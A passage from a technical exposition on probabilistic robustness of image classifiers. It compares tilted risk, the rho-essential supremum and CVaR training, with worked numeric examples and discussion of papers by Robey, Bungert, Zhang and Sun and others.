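$$T_t = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[e^{t\,\ell(\delta)}\big]$$

and the objective is its average over the data. As $t \to 0$ it approaches the average loss, and as $t \to \infty$ the essential supremum. In the running example with $t = 1$,

$$T_1 = \log\frac{985\,e^{0.1} + 14\,e^{2} + e^{8}}{1000} = \log 4.173 \approx 1.43$$

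and $T_5 \approx 6.62$.

Its gradient shows what training on it does. Differentiating with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$, the chain rule produces a factor of $t$ that cancels the $1/t$ in front:

$$\nabla_\theta T_t = \frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[t\,e^{t\ell(\delta)}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\delta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\ell(\delta)}\big]} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(\delta)\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\delta)\big], \qquad w(\delta) = \frac{e^{t\ell(\delta)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\ell(\delta)}\big]}$$

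This is a weighted average of the gradients at individual perturbations, with weights that grow exponentially with the loss. The gradient of the $L^q$ norm has a similar form, but its weights are proportional to $\ell^{q-1}$ and don't generally average to one. The next table compares the share of the weight each group of perturbations receives.

| Objective | Value | 985 with loss 0.1 | 14 with loss 2 | 1 with loss 8 |
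|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.13 | 98.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| $L^2$ norm | 0.36 | 73.2% | 20.8% | 5.9% |
| $L^{10}$ norm | 4.0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| Tilted, $t = 1$ | 1.43 | 26.1% | 2.5% | 71.4% |
| Tilted, $t = 5$ | 6.62 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The weights in the power mean depend on the ratios between losses, while those in the tilted loss depend on the differences. Doubling every loss therefore leaves the weights of the $L^q$ norm unchanged but has the same effect on the weights of the tilted loss as doubling $t$. The two families are still closely related, because $T_t$ is the logarithm of the $L^t$ norm of $e^{\ell}$. For cross-entropy, $e^{\ell}$ is the reciprocal of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the tilted loss is the logarithm of a power mean of that reciprocal. Path sampling would therefore work for the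 tilted loss too, with an arithmetic mean of the sampled losses instead of a geometric one.

### Tilting over examples and tilting over perturbations

Tilted risk entered this discussion from a different problem. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, tilt over training examples and don't perturb anything:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell(h(x_i),\,y_i)}\Big)$$

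At large positive $t$, the tilted loss approaches the loss on the hardest training example, which is useful when a model neglects a small subgroup. Negative $t$ gives high-loss examples less weight, which helps when they are mislabelled. On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, $t = -2$ raised test accuracy from 28.4% to 45.5%. Li and colleagues call this robustness. It is robustness to bad training data, and it comes from negative $t$, whereas the tilted loss approaches the maximum at large positive $t$. They left adversarial robustness to future work.

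Robey and colleagues restated the formula over perturbations for comparison with their own method. Two images show how this differs from tilting over examples. The network misclassifies the first with a loss of 3, whatever the perturbation. The second is the running example, with a loss of 0.1 before perturbation. Tilting over examples with $t = 1$ gives the first image 95% of the weight and leaves out the second image's failures under perturbation. Tilting over perturbations gives the two images equal weight and puts 71% of the second image's weight on its worst perturbation.

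Li and colleagues have a two-level version that covers both cases. It tilts within groups by one parameter and across groups by another, and they intended it for groups such as classes or subgroups of people. If each group is instead a set of perturbed copies of one image, and the tilt across groups goes to zero, the result is a sampled version of Robey and colleagues' objective.

It isn't clear which version Robey and colleagues ran as a baseline. Their main text lists "tilted ERM" as a variant of ordinary training, citing Li and colleagues, and mentions random perturbations only for a separate baseline. But their appendix says they chose $t$ for the perturbation formula, from six values between 0.1 and 50. The baseline's results are therefore weak evidence about tilting over perturbations.

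Later work on tilted risk still applies the tilt to training examples. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2024) bounds the gap between the tilted risk on the training data and the true risk for negative $t$, including for unbounded losses, and studies how outliers in the training data affect that gap. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) applies tilting to outlier detection and robust regression. Neither paper's results apply to an adversary at test time.

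### Gradients at large t

Robey and colleagues say that the gradient of the tilted objective becomes unstable when $t$ is large and the classifier is a deep network. They report no experiment that tests this, but there are good reasons to expect it.

One is curvature. Differentiating the gradient again gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta T_t = \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla^2_\theta \ell\big] + t\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\nabla_\theta \ell\big)$$

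where $\mathrm{Cov}_w$ is the covariance of the individual gradients under the weights $w$. The second term has a factor of $t$, so wherever high-loss perturbations pull the parameters in different directions, the gradient changes quickly. At $t = 50$, a perturbation whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight. A small update that reverses their order moves nearly all the weight from one to the other. Li and colleagues prove, for their version and under assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy, that the maximum curvature near the solution grows in proportion to $t$. Gradient descent then needs smaller steps.

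Sampling adds another problem. With 20 random perturbations per update and $t = 1$, about 98% of samples in the running example miss the perturbation with loss 8. The estimated tilted loss is then usually 0.1 and sometimes about 0.35. In the other 2% it is 5.0, and that one perturbation gets over 99% of the weight. The true value is 1.43, and hardly any single update comes near it. (Very large exponentials can also overflow the computer's number format, but subtracting the largest loss before exponentiating fixes that.)

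There is some evidence that a large $t$ need not slow training much. Li and colleagues tuned positive $t$ over values up to 200, and every value they tested needed at most about twice as many iterations as ordinary training. However, they tilted over a fixed training set, where the same hard examples recur, which does not happen with fresh random perturbations. The maximum itself also has abrupt gradient changes, and adversarial training handles them reasonably well by searching for the maximum. The instability makes a large $t$ unattractive mainly because random sampling has the drawbacks of the worst case without PGD's ability to find it.

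### What q and t tell a user

The remaining criticism is that neither parameter is clearly related to how robust the trained classifier will be. Choosing $t = 1$ or $q = 10$ does not specify what share of perturbations must be safe.

In the running example, suppose training reduces the loss on the one perturbation with loss 8 to 0.1. The tilted loss at $t = 1$ drops from 1.43 to 0.18, although the failure share only falls from 1.5% to 1.4%. Correcting the other 14 failures instead would cut the failure share to 0.1% but lower the tilted loss only from 1.43 to 1.41. A user who cares about the failure share would therefore want the second correction, even though minimizing the tilted loss strongly favors the first.

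This criticism is slightly too broad, though, because under the 0-1 loss it is easy to see how $q$ affects the weight given to rare errors. The $L^q$ norm is then the failure share raised to the power $1/q$, so an input with a failure share of 1.5% counts as 0.66 of a complete failure when $q = 10$ and 0.96 when $q = 100$. However, networks don't train on the 0-1 loss, and this interpretation doesn't hold under cross-entropy.

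There is also an interpretation of $t$ as a price. By a standard identity,

$$T_t = \sup_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q}\big[\ell(\delta)\big] - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r)\Big\}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution $Q$ departs from $r$. The adversary may draw perturbations from any distribution but pays $1/t$ per unit of departure. In the running example with $t = 1$, the best choice of $Q$ has an average loss of 5.79 and costs 4.36, which leaves 1.43. (Some objectives that charge an adversary for distance use a similar entropic smoothing.) This gives $t$ a definite meaning, though hardly one that would help a hospital choose a value for its scanner.

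A more practical reply is that $t$ and the achieved loss together limit the failure share. Under cross-entropy, a wrong answer means that the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Markov's inequality then gives

$$\text{failure share} \;\le\; e^{\,t\,(T_t - 0.693)}$$

An input with a tilted loss of 0.2 at $t = 10$ therefore has a failure share of at most 0.7%. Choosing the best $t$ for a bound of this kind leads to EVaR, a measure of tail risk. But the bound is available only after training, when the loss is known, and it can be very loose. In the running example, the best choice of $t$ gives a bound of about 80%, while the true failure share is 1.5%.

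Robey and colleagues prefer a different parameter, the tolerance level $\rho$, which directly sets the share of perturbations that may fail. But in their experiments they chose $\rho$ by cross-validation, as they did $q$ and $t$, and the candidate values went up to 4.0, although a share can't exceed 1.

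## Tolerating a fixed share of failing perturbations

The worst-case 0-1 loss counts an input as a failure if any allowed perturbation causes an error. Robey and colleagues count it only if its failure share is greater than the tolerance level $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(h;\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim r}[h(x+\delta) \neq y] > \rho\big]\Big]$$

At $\rho = 0.01$, a classifier can misclassify up to 1% of the random perturbations of an image without penalty. In the running example, it misclassifies 1.5% of the input's perturbations, so the input fails at $\rho = 0.01$ and passes at $\rho = 0.05$.

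The tolerance $\rho$ is easy to interpret, but the risk is the share of inputs that fail, which only loosely limits how often random perturbations cause errors. If a share $R$ of inputs fail at tolerance $\rho$, the average share of perturbations that cause errors can be anywhere from $\rho R$ to $R + \rho(1-R)$. With $R$ at 10% and $\rho$ at 1%, the range is 0.1% to 10.9%. The tolerance suits someone who needs the classifier to be reliable on each input, such as each patient's scan, and not just on average.

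### From "for all" to "with high probability"

The definition above works only for the 0-1 loss. To extend it, Robey and colleagues rewrite the maximum loss as the smallest number that no perturbation exceeds. Writing $\ell(\delta)$ for the loss at $x+\delta$ again,

$$\sup_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(\delta) = \min\{t : \ell(\delta) \le t \ \text{ for all } \delta \in \Delta\}$$

They then relax the constraint, so that the loss may exceed the number with probability at most $\rho$:

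$$\rho\text{-ess sup}\; \ell = \inf\{u : \mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim r}[\ell(\delta) > u] \le \rho\}$$

This is the $\rho$-essential supremum, a quantile of the loss. (They first write the constraint as a probability strictly above $1-\rho$, which is impossible at $\rho = 0$, but their formal definition, given here, allows equality.) At $\rho = 0$ the quantile is the ordinary essential supremum, and it never increases as $\rho$ rises. Under the 0-1 loss it equals 1 exactly when the failure share exceeds $\rho$, which recovers the original definition.

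Operations researchers call this kind of condition a chance constraint. Robey and colleagues trace the idea to a 1958 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds on planning for heating oil, and cite later uses in control theory. A supplier who insists on meeting demand in every conceivable winter must stock enough for the most extreme one, whereas a supplier who accepts a 1% chance of running short can stock much less. Unlike the weather, however, an adversary deliberately searches for the cases that the constraint leaves out.

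In the running example, the quantile takes three values:

| Tolerance level | $\rho$-essential supremum |
|---|---|
| below 0.001 | 8 |
| from 0.001 to just under 0.015 | 2 |
| 0.015 and above | 0.1 |

The same classifier therefore has a value of 2 at $\rho = 0.01$ and 0.1 at $\rho = 0.05$. The larger tolerance covers all 15 failures, so the quantile equals the loss of a perturbation that the classifier gets right.

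A quantile depends on where the tail of the loss begins, not on how large the losses in the tail are. At $\rho = 0.01$, the single worst perturbation could have a loss of 8,000 and the value would still be 2. The value can also stay the same when training corrects some of the failures. Suppose training corrects four of the 14 perturbations with loss 2. Eleven failures remain, which is 1.1% of the total, and the value is still 2. Correcting a fifth lowers it to 0.1, and correcting the other ten changes nothing. The worst-case 0-1 loss jumps when the failure share rises above zero, and the tolerance moves this jump to $\rho$ without making it more gradual. This makes the quantile hard to train on, so Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, an average over the tail.

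The quantile has a clear meaning under cross-entropy. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the $\rho$-essential supremum of the loss at an input is below that, at most a fraction $\rho$ of the input's perturbations are misclassified.

At the lenient end, the quantile doesn't generally turn into the average. At $\rho = 1/2$ it is the median loss, which equals the mean if the distribution of the loss is symmetric. Robey and colleagues state that a symmetric perturbation distribution is enough, but it isn't. If $\delta$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and the loss is $\delta^2$, the median loss is 1/4 and the mean is 1/3. They also point out that users will mostly want $\rho$ close to zero, where this doesn't matter.

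### Two Gaussian classes

The main theoretical argument for a tolerance is that it can remove the conflict with clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues prove this for a simple model, in their Proposition 4.1. The label is $+1$ with probability $\pi$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label $y$, the input follows a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. The perturbations are uniform over a ball of Euclidean radius $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon < \|\mu\|$, and only linear classifiers compete. For $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2, the best of them is

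$$h^\star(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x^\top\mu\,\Big(1 - \frac{v_\rho}{\|\mu\|}\Big) - \frac{q}{2}\Big), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here $v_\rho$ is the distance from the centre of the ball to a spherical cap that contains a share $\rho$ of the ball's volume. The ordinary optimal classifier has the same formula with $v_\rho = 0$, so tolerating a share $\rho$ shrinks the mean by the cap distance.

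The reason is that a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. If the boundary cuts through the ball around a correctly classified input, the failing perturbations are exactly those in the cap on the far side. Their share exceeds $\rho$ when the input is closer to the boundary than $v_\rho$. So for a linear classifier, tolerating a share $\rho$ of failures at radius $\epsilon$ is the same as tolerating none at the smaller radius $v_\rho$. Dobriban and colleagues had already found the optimal classifier for the worst case, and the same solution applies here with $v_\rho$ in place of $\epsilon$.

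At $\rho = 0$ the cap is a single point and $v_0 = \epsilon$. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the cap distance shrinks as the dimension grows:

$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Random noise of a fixed length has little effect along any one direction in many dimensions, so the risk approaches the best standard risk:

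$$\mathrm{PR}(h^\star;\rho) - \mathrm{SR}(h_{\mathrm{Bayes}}) = \begin{cases} O(1/\sqrt{d}) & 0 < \rho \le 1/2 \\ \text{constant} & \rho = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classes are equally common, $\|\mu\| = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$. The best standard risk is 2.3% and the best worst-case risk is 15.9%, whatever the dimension. At $\rho = 0.01$, the best probabilistic risk is 3.8% in 100 dimensions and 2.4% in 10,000.

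When the classes are equally common, $q = 0$, and the shrinking factor has no effect on the sign. The same classifier, $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top\mu)$, is then optimal for all three risks. So the gap disappears because the test gets easier, not because the tolerance lets the learner find a better classifier. Shrinking the mean changes the optimal classifier only when one class is rarer, by moving the boundary further towards that class.

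Of the model's assumptions, the normal distribution matters least to the result. For a linear classifier, the probabilistic risk exceeds the standard risk only by the share of inputs that are correctly classified and lie within $v_\rho$ of the boundary. That share is small unless the data are concentrated in a thin band around the boundary.

Linearity matters much more, because a linear boundary makes the failing perturbations form a cap. With a curved boundary, a thin spike of misclassified points can reach almost to the input while occupying very little volume.

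The fixed Euclidean radius is just as important. If every coordinate may change by a fixed amount, as with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, the typical length of a perturbation grows like $\sqrt{d}$ and cancels the $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the formula. A random perturbation then moves the input towards the boundary by about the same distance in any dimension. With $\|\mu\|$ fixed, the gap no longer vanishes, though it can still be far smaller than the worst-case gap. The image experiments by Robey and colleagues all use per-pixel limits, so this theorem doesn't explain them directly.

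They prove the same contrast for linear regression with squared loss, again for a Euclidean ball of fixed radius. They also prove that the relaxation reduces the training data needed for a specially constructed class of classifiers.

### How overlapping classes limit the achievable accuracy

Even the best classifier for the two Gaussian classes makes some errors, because the classes overlap. This unavoidable part of the standard risk is called the Bayes error. Photo classification can have it too. Zhang and Sun (2024) report in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun derive a limit on probabilistic robustness that applies to any data distribution and any classifier.

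In their definition, an input is a success if the classifier labels it correctly and at most a share $\rho$ of its perturbations change the answer. Let the perturbations be uniform over a box that allows each of $n$ coordinates to change by up to $\epsilon$. The share of successes can then never exceed the best *worst-case* robust accuracy for a smaller box, with the limit

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon\,\big(1 - (2\rho)^{1/n}\big)$$

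If two successful inputs have different labels and their boxes overlap, the classifier gets every point in the overlap wrong for at least one of them, so the overlap can take up at most a share $2\rho$ of a box. Two boxes whose centres differ by at most $D$ in each coordinate share at least $(1 - D/2\epsilon)^n$ of their volume, so the centres must differ by at least $2\epsilon'$ in some coordinate. Boxes of size $\epsilon'$ around the two inputs therefore don't overlap, and a classifier that gives each of these smaller boxes the label of its centre is robust to every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon'$.

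Zhang and Sun reach the bound differently, but their argument has a weak point. They argue that an optimal classifier always gives an input the answer it gives most often to the surrounding perturbations, and conclude that taking a majority vote over perturbations always helps. But their proof changes the answer at only one input, while voting everywhere also changes the answers at its neighbours.

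A classifier that answers "cat" exactly inside the box around one picture of a cat, and "dog" everywhere else, classifies every perturbation of that picture correctly. In high dimensions, however, most of the box around a typical perturbation lies outside the original box. A majority vote over the box around each point would therefore change the answer to "dog" for nearly all perturbations of the picture.

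In the experiments, however, voting over 100 perturbations improved all twelve combinations of training method and data set by 0.1 to 5.3 points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, for a network trained with ordinary data augmentation.

The same weak point affects the claim that, at the optimum, every probabilistically robust input is fully robust within a smaller region. A classifier with a thin region of errors that reaches almost to the input can have the same loss as one without it. The claim holds only if the classifier follows the local majority everywhere, which a trained network may not do.

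The width of the smaller box depends heavily on the dimension. With $\rho = 0.1$, it is 55% of the original width in two dimensions but only about 0.05% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates. In high dimensions the bound is therefore hardly stricter than the Bayes error. This matches Zhang and Sun's estimates for two image sets, where the upper limit on probabilistic robust accuracy was close to the limit on clean accuracy and more than 27 points above the worst-case limit. On Chan, a test problem whose classes vary on a fine scale, the limit on probabilistic robust accuracy was instead close to the worst-case limit and more than 20 points below the clean limit. The probabilistic limit never falls as $\rho$ increases. On Chan and another small problem, it rose steeply at tolerances around 0.1 and hardly at all by 0.4.

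These limits are estimates, and the one for CIFAR-10 looks too low. With perturbations of up to 2/255 and $\rho = 0.1$, a network trained by the method of Robey and colleagues came within 0.2 points of the limit, which puts the limit at about 91%. Yet Robey and colleagues reported 91.45% at the same tolerance with perturbations four times as large. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that a classifier can exceed the estimate by overfitting the data sample. The two measures also differ slightly, because Robey and colleagues don't require the classifier to label the unperturbed image correctly.

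### Misclassified inputs that cost nothing

*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) starts from that difference in definition and shows that the original loss can be zero on an input that the classifier gets wrong.

A classifier can have zero probabilistic risk and a high standard risk, even in one dimension. In this example, half of the inputs are at 0 with label 0, half are at 3 with label 1, and perturbations are uniform between $-1$ and $1$. The classifier answers 1 above 1.5 and between $-0.005$ and $0.005$, and 0 elsewhere. It misclassifies every unperturbed input at 0, so its standard risk is 50%. But only 0.5% of the perturbations of those inputs land in the interval around 0, which is less than the tolerated share $\rho = 0.01$, so its probabilistic risk is zero.

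When $\rho$ is below 1/2, a linear classifier can't misclassify the centre of a ball and still keep the share of failing perturbations within $\rho$, because a flat boundary that puts the centre on the wrong side puts at least half of the ball there too. The result for two Gaussian classes is therefore unaffected.

The repair is to count the error at the input as well. Write $\varphi_h(x,y)$ for the failure share. The modified risk is

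$$\mathrm{ProbR}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y],\; \mathbb{1}[\varphi_h(x,y) > \rho]\big\}\Big]$$

which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ProbR}(h) = \mathrm{SR}(h) + \underbrace{\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[h(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ \varphi_h(x,y) > \rho\big]}_{\text{probabilistic perimeter}}$$

In the one-dimensional example, the modified risk is 50%. It equals one minus the accuracy that Zhang and Sun study. For other losses, Bungert and colleagues take the larger of the loss at the unperturbed input and the $\rho$-essential supremum.

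They call the second part a perimeter because it penalises the size of the decision boundary. Worst-case risk splits in the same way, into the standard risk and the share of correctly classified inputs that an allowed perturbation can push across the boundary.

In one dimension, the boundary is a set of thresholds. A correctly classified input at distance $s$ from a threshold has a failure share of $(\epsilon - s)/2\epsilon$, which exceeds $\rho$ when $s < \epsilon(1-2\rho)$. If the data are spread smoothly, each threshold therefore adds about $\epsilon(1-2\rho)$ times the density of the data around it to the penalty. A classifier with ten thresholds in equally dense places has ten times the penalty of a classifier with one.

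In higher dimensions, Bungert and colleagues prove that for a smooth boundary, the perimeter divided by $\epsilon$ approaches a weighted area of the boundary as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. For uniform perturbations, the weight is proportional to the density of the data. The weight is zero when $\rho \ge 1/2$, because if the boundary is nearly flat, at most half of the ball around a correctly classified point lies on the wrong side.

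### A family of penalties

The step at $\rho$ is only one way to charge for a failure share. Bungert and colleagues allow any function $\Psi$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$:

$$\mathrm{ProbR}_\Psi(h) = \mathrm{SR}(h) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)=y]\;\Psi\big(\varphi_h(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The original version also generalises, to $\mathrm{R}_\Psi(h) = \mathbb{E}[\Psi(\varphi_h(x,y))]$, which has no separate penalty for an error at the unperturbed input. The table gives the penalty for the running example, where 1.5% of perturbations fail and the model is correct on the unperturbed input.

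| $\Psi(t)$ | What it charges for | Charge at $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if $t > \rho$, otherwise 0 | a failure share above the tolerance | 0 |
| $\min\{t/\rho, 1\}$ | the failure share, up to a cap at $\rho$ | 0.3 |
| $t$ | the failure share itself | 0.015 |
| 1 if $t > 0$, otherwise 0 | any failures with positive probability | 1 |

The ramp $\min\{t/\rho, 1\}$ is the smallest concave function that is never below the step. It also equals the CVaR of the 0-1 loss, so the objective that Robey and colleagues introduced to make training feasible belongs to this family. Unlike the step, the ramp decreases with every correction once the failure share is below $\rho$. It also keeps some penalty on the boundary when $\rho$ is 1/2 or more.

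### Whether an optimal classifier exists

A theorem about "the optimal classifier" applies only if some classifier attains the minimum risk. Robey and colleagues found an explicit optimum only for linear classifiers and Gaussian classes. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for any data distribution, an optimal classifier exists for both versions of the risk if $\Psi$ is concave and nondecreasing, which is true of the ramp but not the step.

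For the step, they prove existence only among soft classifiers, which output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a definite label. These include neural networks with continuous activation functions and a fixed limit on the size of their parameters.

For example, let two inputs with different labels be so close that their perturbation balls share 10% of their volume, and let the tolerance be $\rho = 0.09$. A classifier that divides the overlap equally between the labels has a failure share of 5% at each input, so its loss is zero. The division can consist of two large pieces or a thousand thin stripes. As the stripes get thinner, the classifiers approach a limit that gives each label weight one half throughout the overlap, which no definite classifier does. Rounding this limit gives the whole overlap to one label, so the other input has a failure share of 10%, which exceeds the tolerance.

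Optimal classifiers exist here, since any of the striped ones is optimal. But the general method of proof, which finds an optimal soft classifier and then rounds it, fails. Bungert and colleagues show that when $\Psi$ is concave, rounding at almost any threshold gives a definite classifier that is also optimal.

### The limits at both ends

Whether the objective passes the interpolation test that Robey and colleagues set depends on the version of the risk.

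The two versions behave differently at the lenient end. With the ramp at $\rho = 1$, the original version is the perturbation-averaged risk, and the modified one is the standard risk plus the average failure share of correctly classified inputs. Bungert and colleagues also let $\rho$ grow beyond 1, where it is no longer a share but the formula still works. At $\rho = 4$, for example, the ramp equals a quarter of the failure share. As $\rho$ grows, the modified risk converges to the standard risk, while the original converges to zero for every classifier and doesn't equal the standard risk at any value of $\rho$.

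As $\rho$ goes to zero, the lowest achievable value of either version converges to the lowest achievable worst-case risk. This holds when the learner may choose any measurable classifier and the perturbation distribution covers the whole ball, as a uniform distribution does. The convergence does not necessarily extend to the classifiers that achieve these values.

Another example on the line shows why. Perturbations are uniform with $\epsilon = 1$, and there are three inputs:

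| Position | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 40% |

The intervals around 0.9 and 2.5 overlap, so no classifier can be fully robust at both. Giving up full robustness at 0.9 gives the lowest worst-case risk, 20%. One classifier that achieves this outputs 1 between 1.5 and 3.5 and 0 everywhere else.

Changing the classifier's answer at the single point 0.9 to 1 leaves both versions of the probabilistic risk at 20% in the limit $\rho \to 0$, because the input at 0.9 already counted toward the risk and a random perturbation of the input at 0 has no chance of hitting that point. The altered classifier is therefore still optimal. But an adversary can move the input at 0 to 0.9 and cause an error, which raises the worst-case risk to 60%.

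Bungert and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the perturbation distribution. Half of the perturbations remain uniform over the ball, and the other half move the input to another data point within the ball, drawn from the data distribution. A random perturbation of the input at 0 then has a real chance of landing on 0.9. With this distribution, any limit of optimal classifiers as $\rho \to 0$ is also optimal for the worst case, apart from changes on a set of probability zero.

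### Misclassified inputs in trained networks

Bungert and colleagues also checked whether trained networks have inputs like the one that the original loss ignores. They took the CIFAR-10 images that a network trained on the original objective misclassified and drew 100 random perturbations of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network misclassified all 100 perturbations too. For a few, it classified most perturbations correctly, so the problem does occur in practice, though rarely.

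Training on the modified objective didn't clearly reduce their number. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since training estimates the tail of the loss from only 20 perturbations per image. Another likely reason is that their theorem ruling out such inputs applies to exact minimisers in the limit $\rho \to 0$, and a network trained at $\rho = 0.01$ meets neither condition. Clean accuracy differed by at most about one point between the original and modified objectives, and neither was consistently ahead.

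## Training on the tail of the loss: CVaR and EVaR

The $\rho$-essential supremum is a poor objective for gradient descent because a small change in the network's parameters affects it only through perturbations whose loss is exactly at the quantile. In the running example at $\rho = 0.05$, training would only improve answers that are already right and would ignore all 15 failures.

The quantile also isn't convex. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 10 on 4% of the perturbations and zero elsewhere, and a second has the same losses on a different 4%. At $\rho = 0.05$ both have a quantile of 0. A classifier whose loss is always the average of theirs has a loss of 5 on 8% of the perturbations, so its quantile is 5, whereas convexity would require it to be at most 0, the average of their quantiles. The quantile has a related flaw in finance, where it is called value at risk. As *Entropic Risk-Averse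 Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) explains, it isn't a "coherent" risk measure, because the risk of a sum can exceed the sum of the risks.

Robey and colleagues therefore train on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst $\rho$ share of perturbations. In the example above, CVaR is 8 for each of the two classifiers and 5 for the one in between.

### The tail average and its threshold

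Papers index CVaR in opposite ways. Robey and colleagues write $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}$ in their objective and $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ for the worst 5% in a plot, but divide by $\rho$ in their algorithm. They also equate the $\rho$-essential supremum with the $\rho$ quantile of the loss, but it is the $1-\rho$ quantile. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this error. Here, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$ always means the average over the worst fraction $\rho$ of losses, as in Bungert and colleagues.

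In the running example, the worst 1% consists of ten perturbations, one with loss 8 and nine with loss 2, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01} = \frac{8 + 9 \times 2}{10} = 2.6$$

The worst 5% includes all 15 failures and 35 perturbations with loss 0.1, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{8 + 14 \times 2 + 35 \times 0.1}{50} = 0.79$$

At $\rho = 1$ CVaR is the plain average, and as $\rho \to 0$ it approaches the essential supremum.

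Computing CVaR this way requires sorting the perturbations by loss. An equivalent formula avoids the sorting by introducing a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[(\ell(\delta) - \alpha)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(z)_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Raising $\alpha$ slightly increases the first term at rate 1 and decreases the second at rate $\mathbb{P}[\ell > \alpha]/\rho$. The two balance when the loss exceeds $\alpha$ with probability $\rho$, so the best $\alpha$ is the quantile itself. In the running example at $\rho = 0.01$, setting $\alpha = 2$ leaves only the worst perturbation above the threshold, by 6, and the formula gives $2 + 100 \times 0.006 = 2.6$. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 3.55, and $\alpha = 8$ gives 8. (Many papers define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile.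 With ties that can differ. Here it would average 15 losses and give 2.4.)

CVaR is never lower than the quantile, and Robey and colleagues cite a result by Nemirovski and Shapiro that it is the tightest convex upper bound. To ensure that the loss exceeds a number $u$ with probability at most $\rho$, we can replace the indicator of $\ell > u$ with a convex function that never lies below it, and require the mean of that function to be at most $\rho$. The lowest convex, nondecreasing candidates are the hinges $(1 + (\ell - u)/s)_+$ with width $s > 0$. Setting $\alpha = u - s$ and solving for the smallest $u$ gives the formula for CVaR above.

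Convexity here means convexity in the losses. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so training remains a non-convex problem. But the minimisation over $\alpha$ is convex for any network, whereas the inner maximisation in adversarial training has many local maxima.

### The algorithm

Robey and colleagues alternate between the threshold and the network. Each image in a training batch has its own $\alpha$, and one update goes like this:

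1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Move each threshold by a gradient step with step size $\eta_\alpha$:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta_\alpha\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\rho M}\,\#\{k : \ell(\delta_k) \ge \alpha\}\Big)$$

3. Repeat the first two steps $T$ times.
4. Update the network's parameters by gradient descent on $\frac{1}{\rho M}\sum_k (\ell(\delta_k) - \alpha)_+$, averaged over the batch.

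The threshold rises if more than $\rho M$ of the sampled losses reach it and falls if fewer do. In the last step, perturbations whose losses are below the threshold have no effect. The researchers used $M = 20$, the largest value they tried, because more samples made the network more robust. Taking more than about ten threshold steps brought little further improvement.

They describe the method as taking considerably less computation than adversarial training. That isn't obvious from the algorithm as listed, which draws fresh perturbations at every threshold step. With $M = 20$ and $T = 10$ it evaluates the network 200 times per image before each update, while ten-step PGD needs ten evaluations and ten gradients. (Later benchmarks have timed CVaR training.)

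### How few perturbations carry the gradient

With the threshold at the quantile, only about $\rho M$ of the $M$ sampled perturbations lie above it. For $\rho = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, that is 0.2 perturbations per image on average. About 82% of images have no sampled perturbation in their worst 1% and contribute nothing to the update. When an image does have one, that perturbation's gradient has a weight of $1/(\rho M) = 5$, a hundred times its weight in a plain average over the sample. Averaging over a batch reduces the gradient noise, as in ordinary noise training, but much less of the batch contributes to the update.

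Small samples also make it harder to distinguish tolerances. If an implementation minimised over $\alpha$ exactly for each set of $M$ sampled perturbations, the result would be the largest sampled loss whenever $M \le 1/\rho$. With 20 perturbations, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.05$ would therefore give the same training objective, so distinguishing them would require more than 20. In the running example, this objective averages about 0.71, which is close to the true $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of 0.79 but far below the $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}$ of 2.6.

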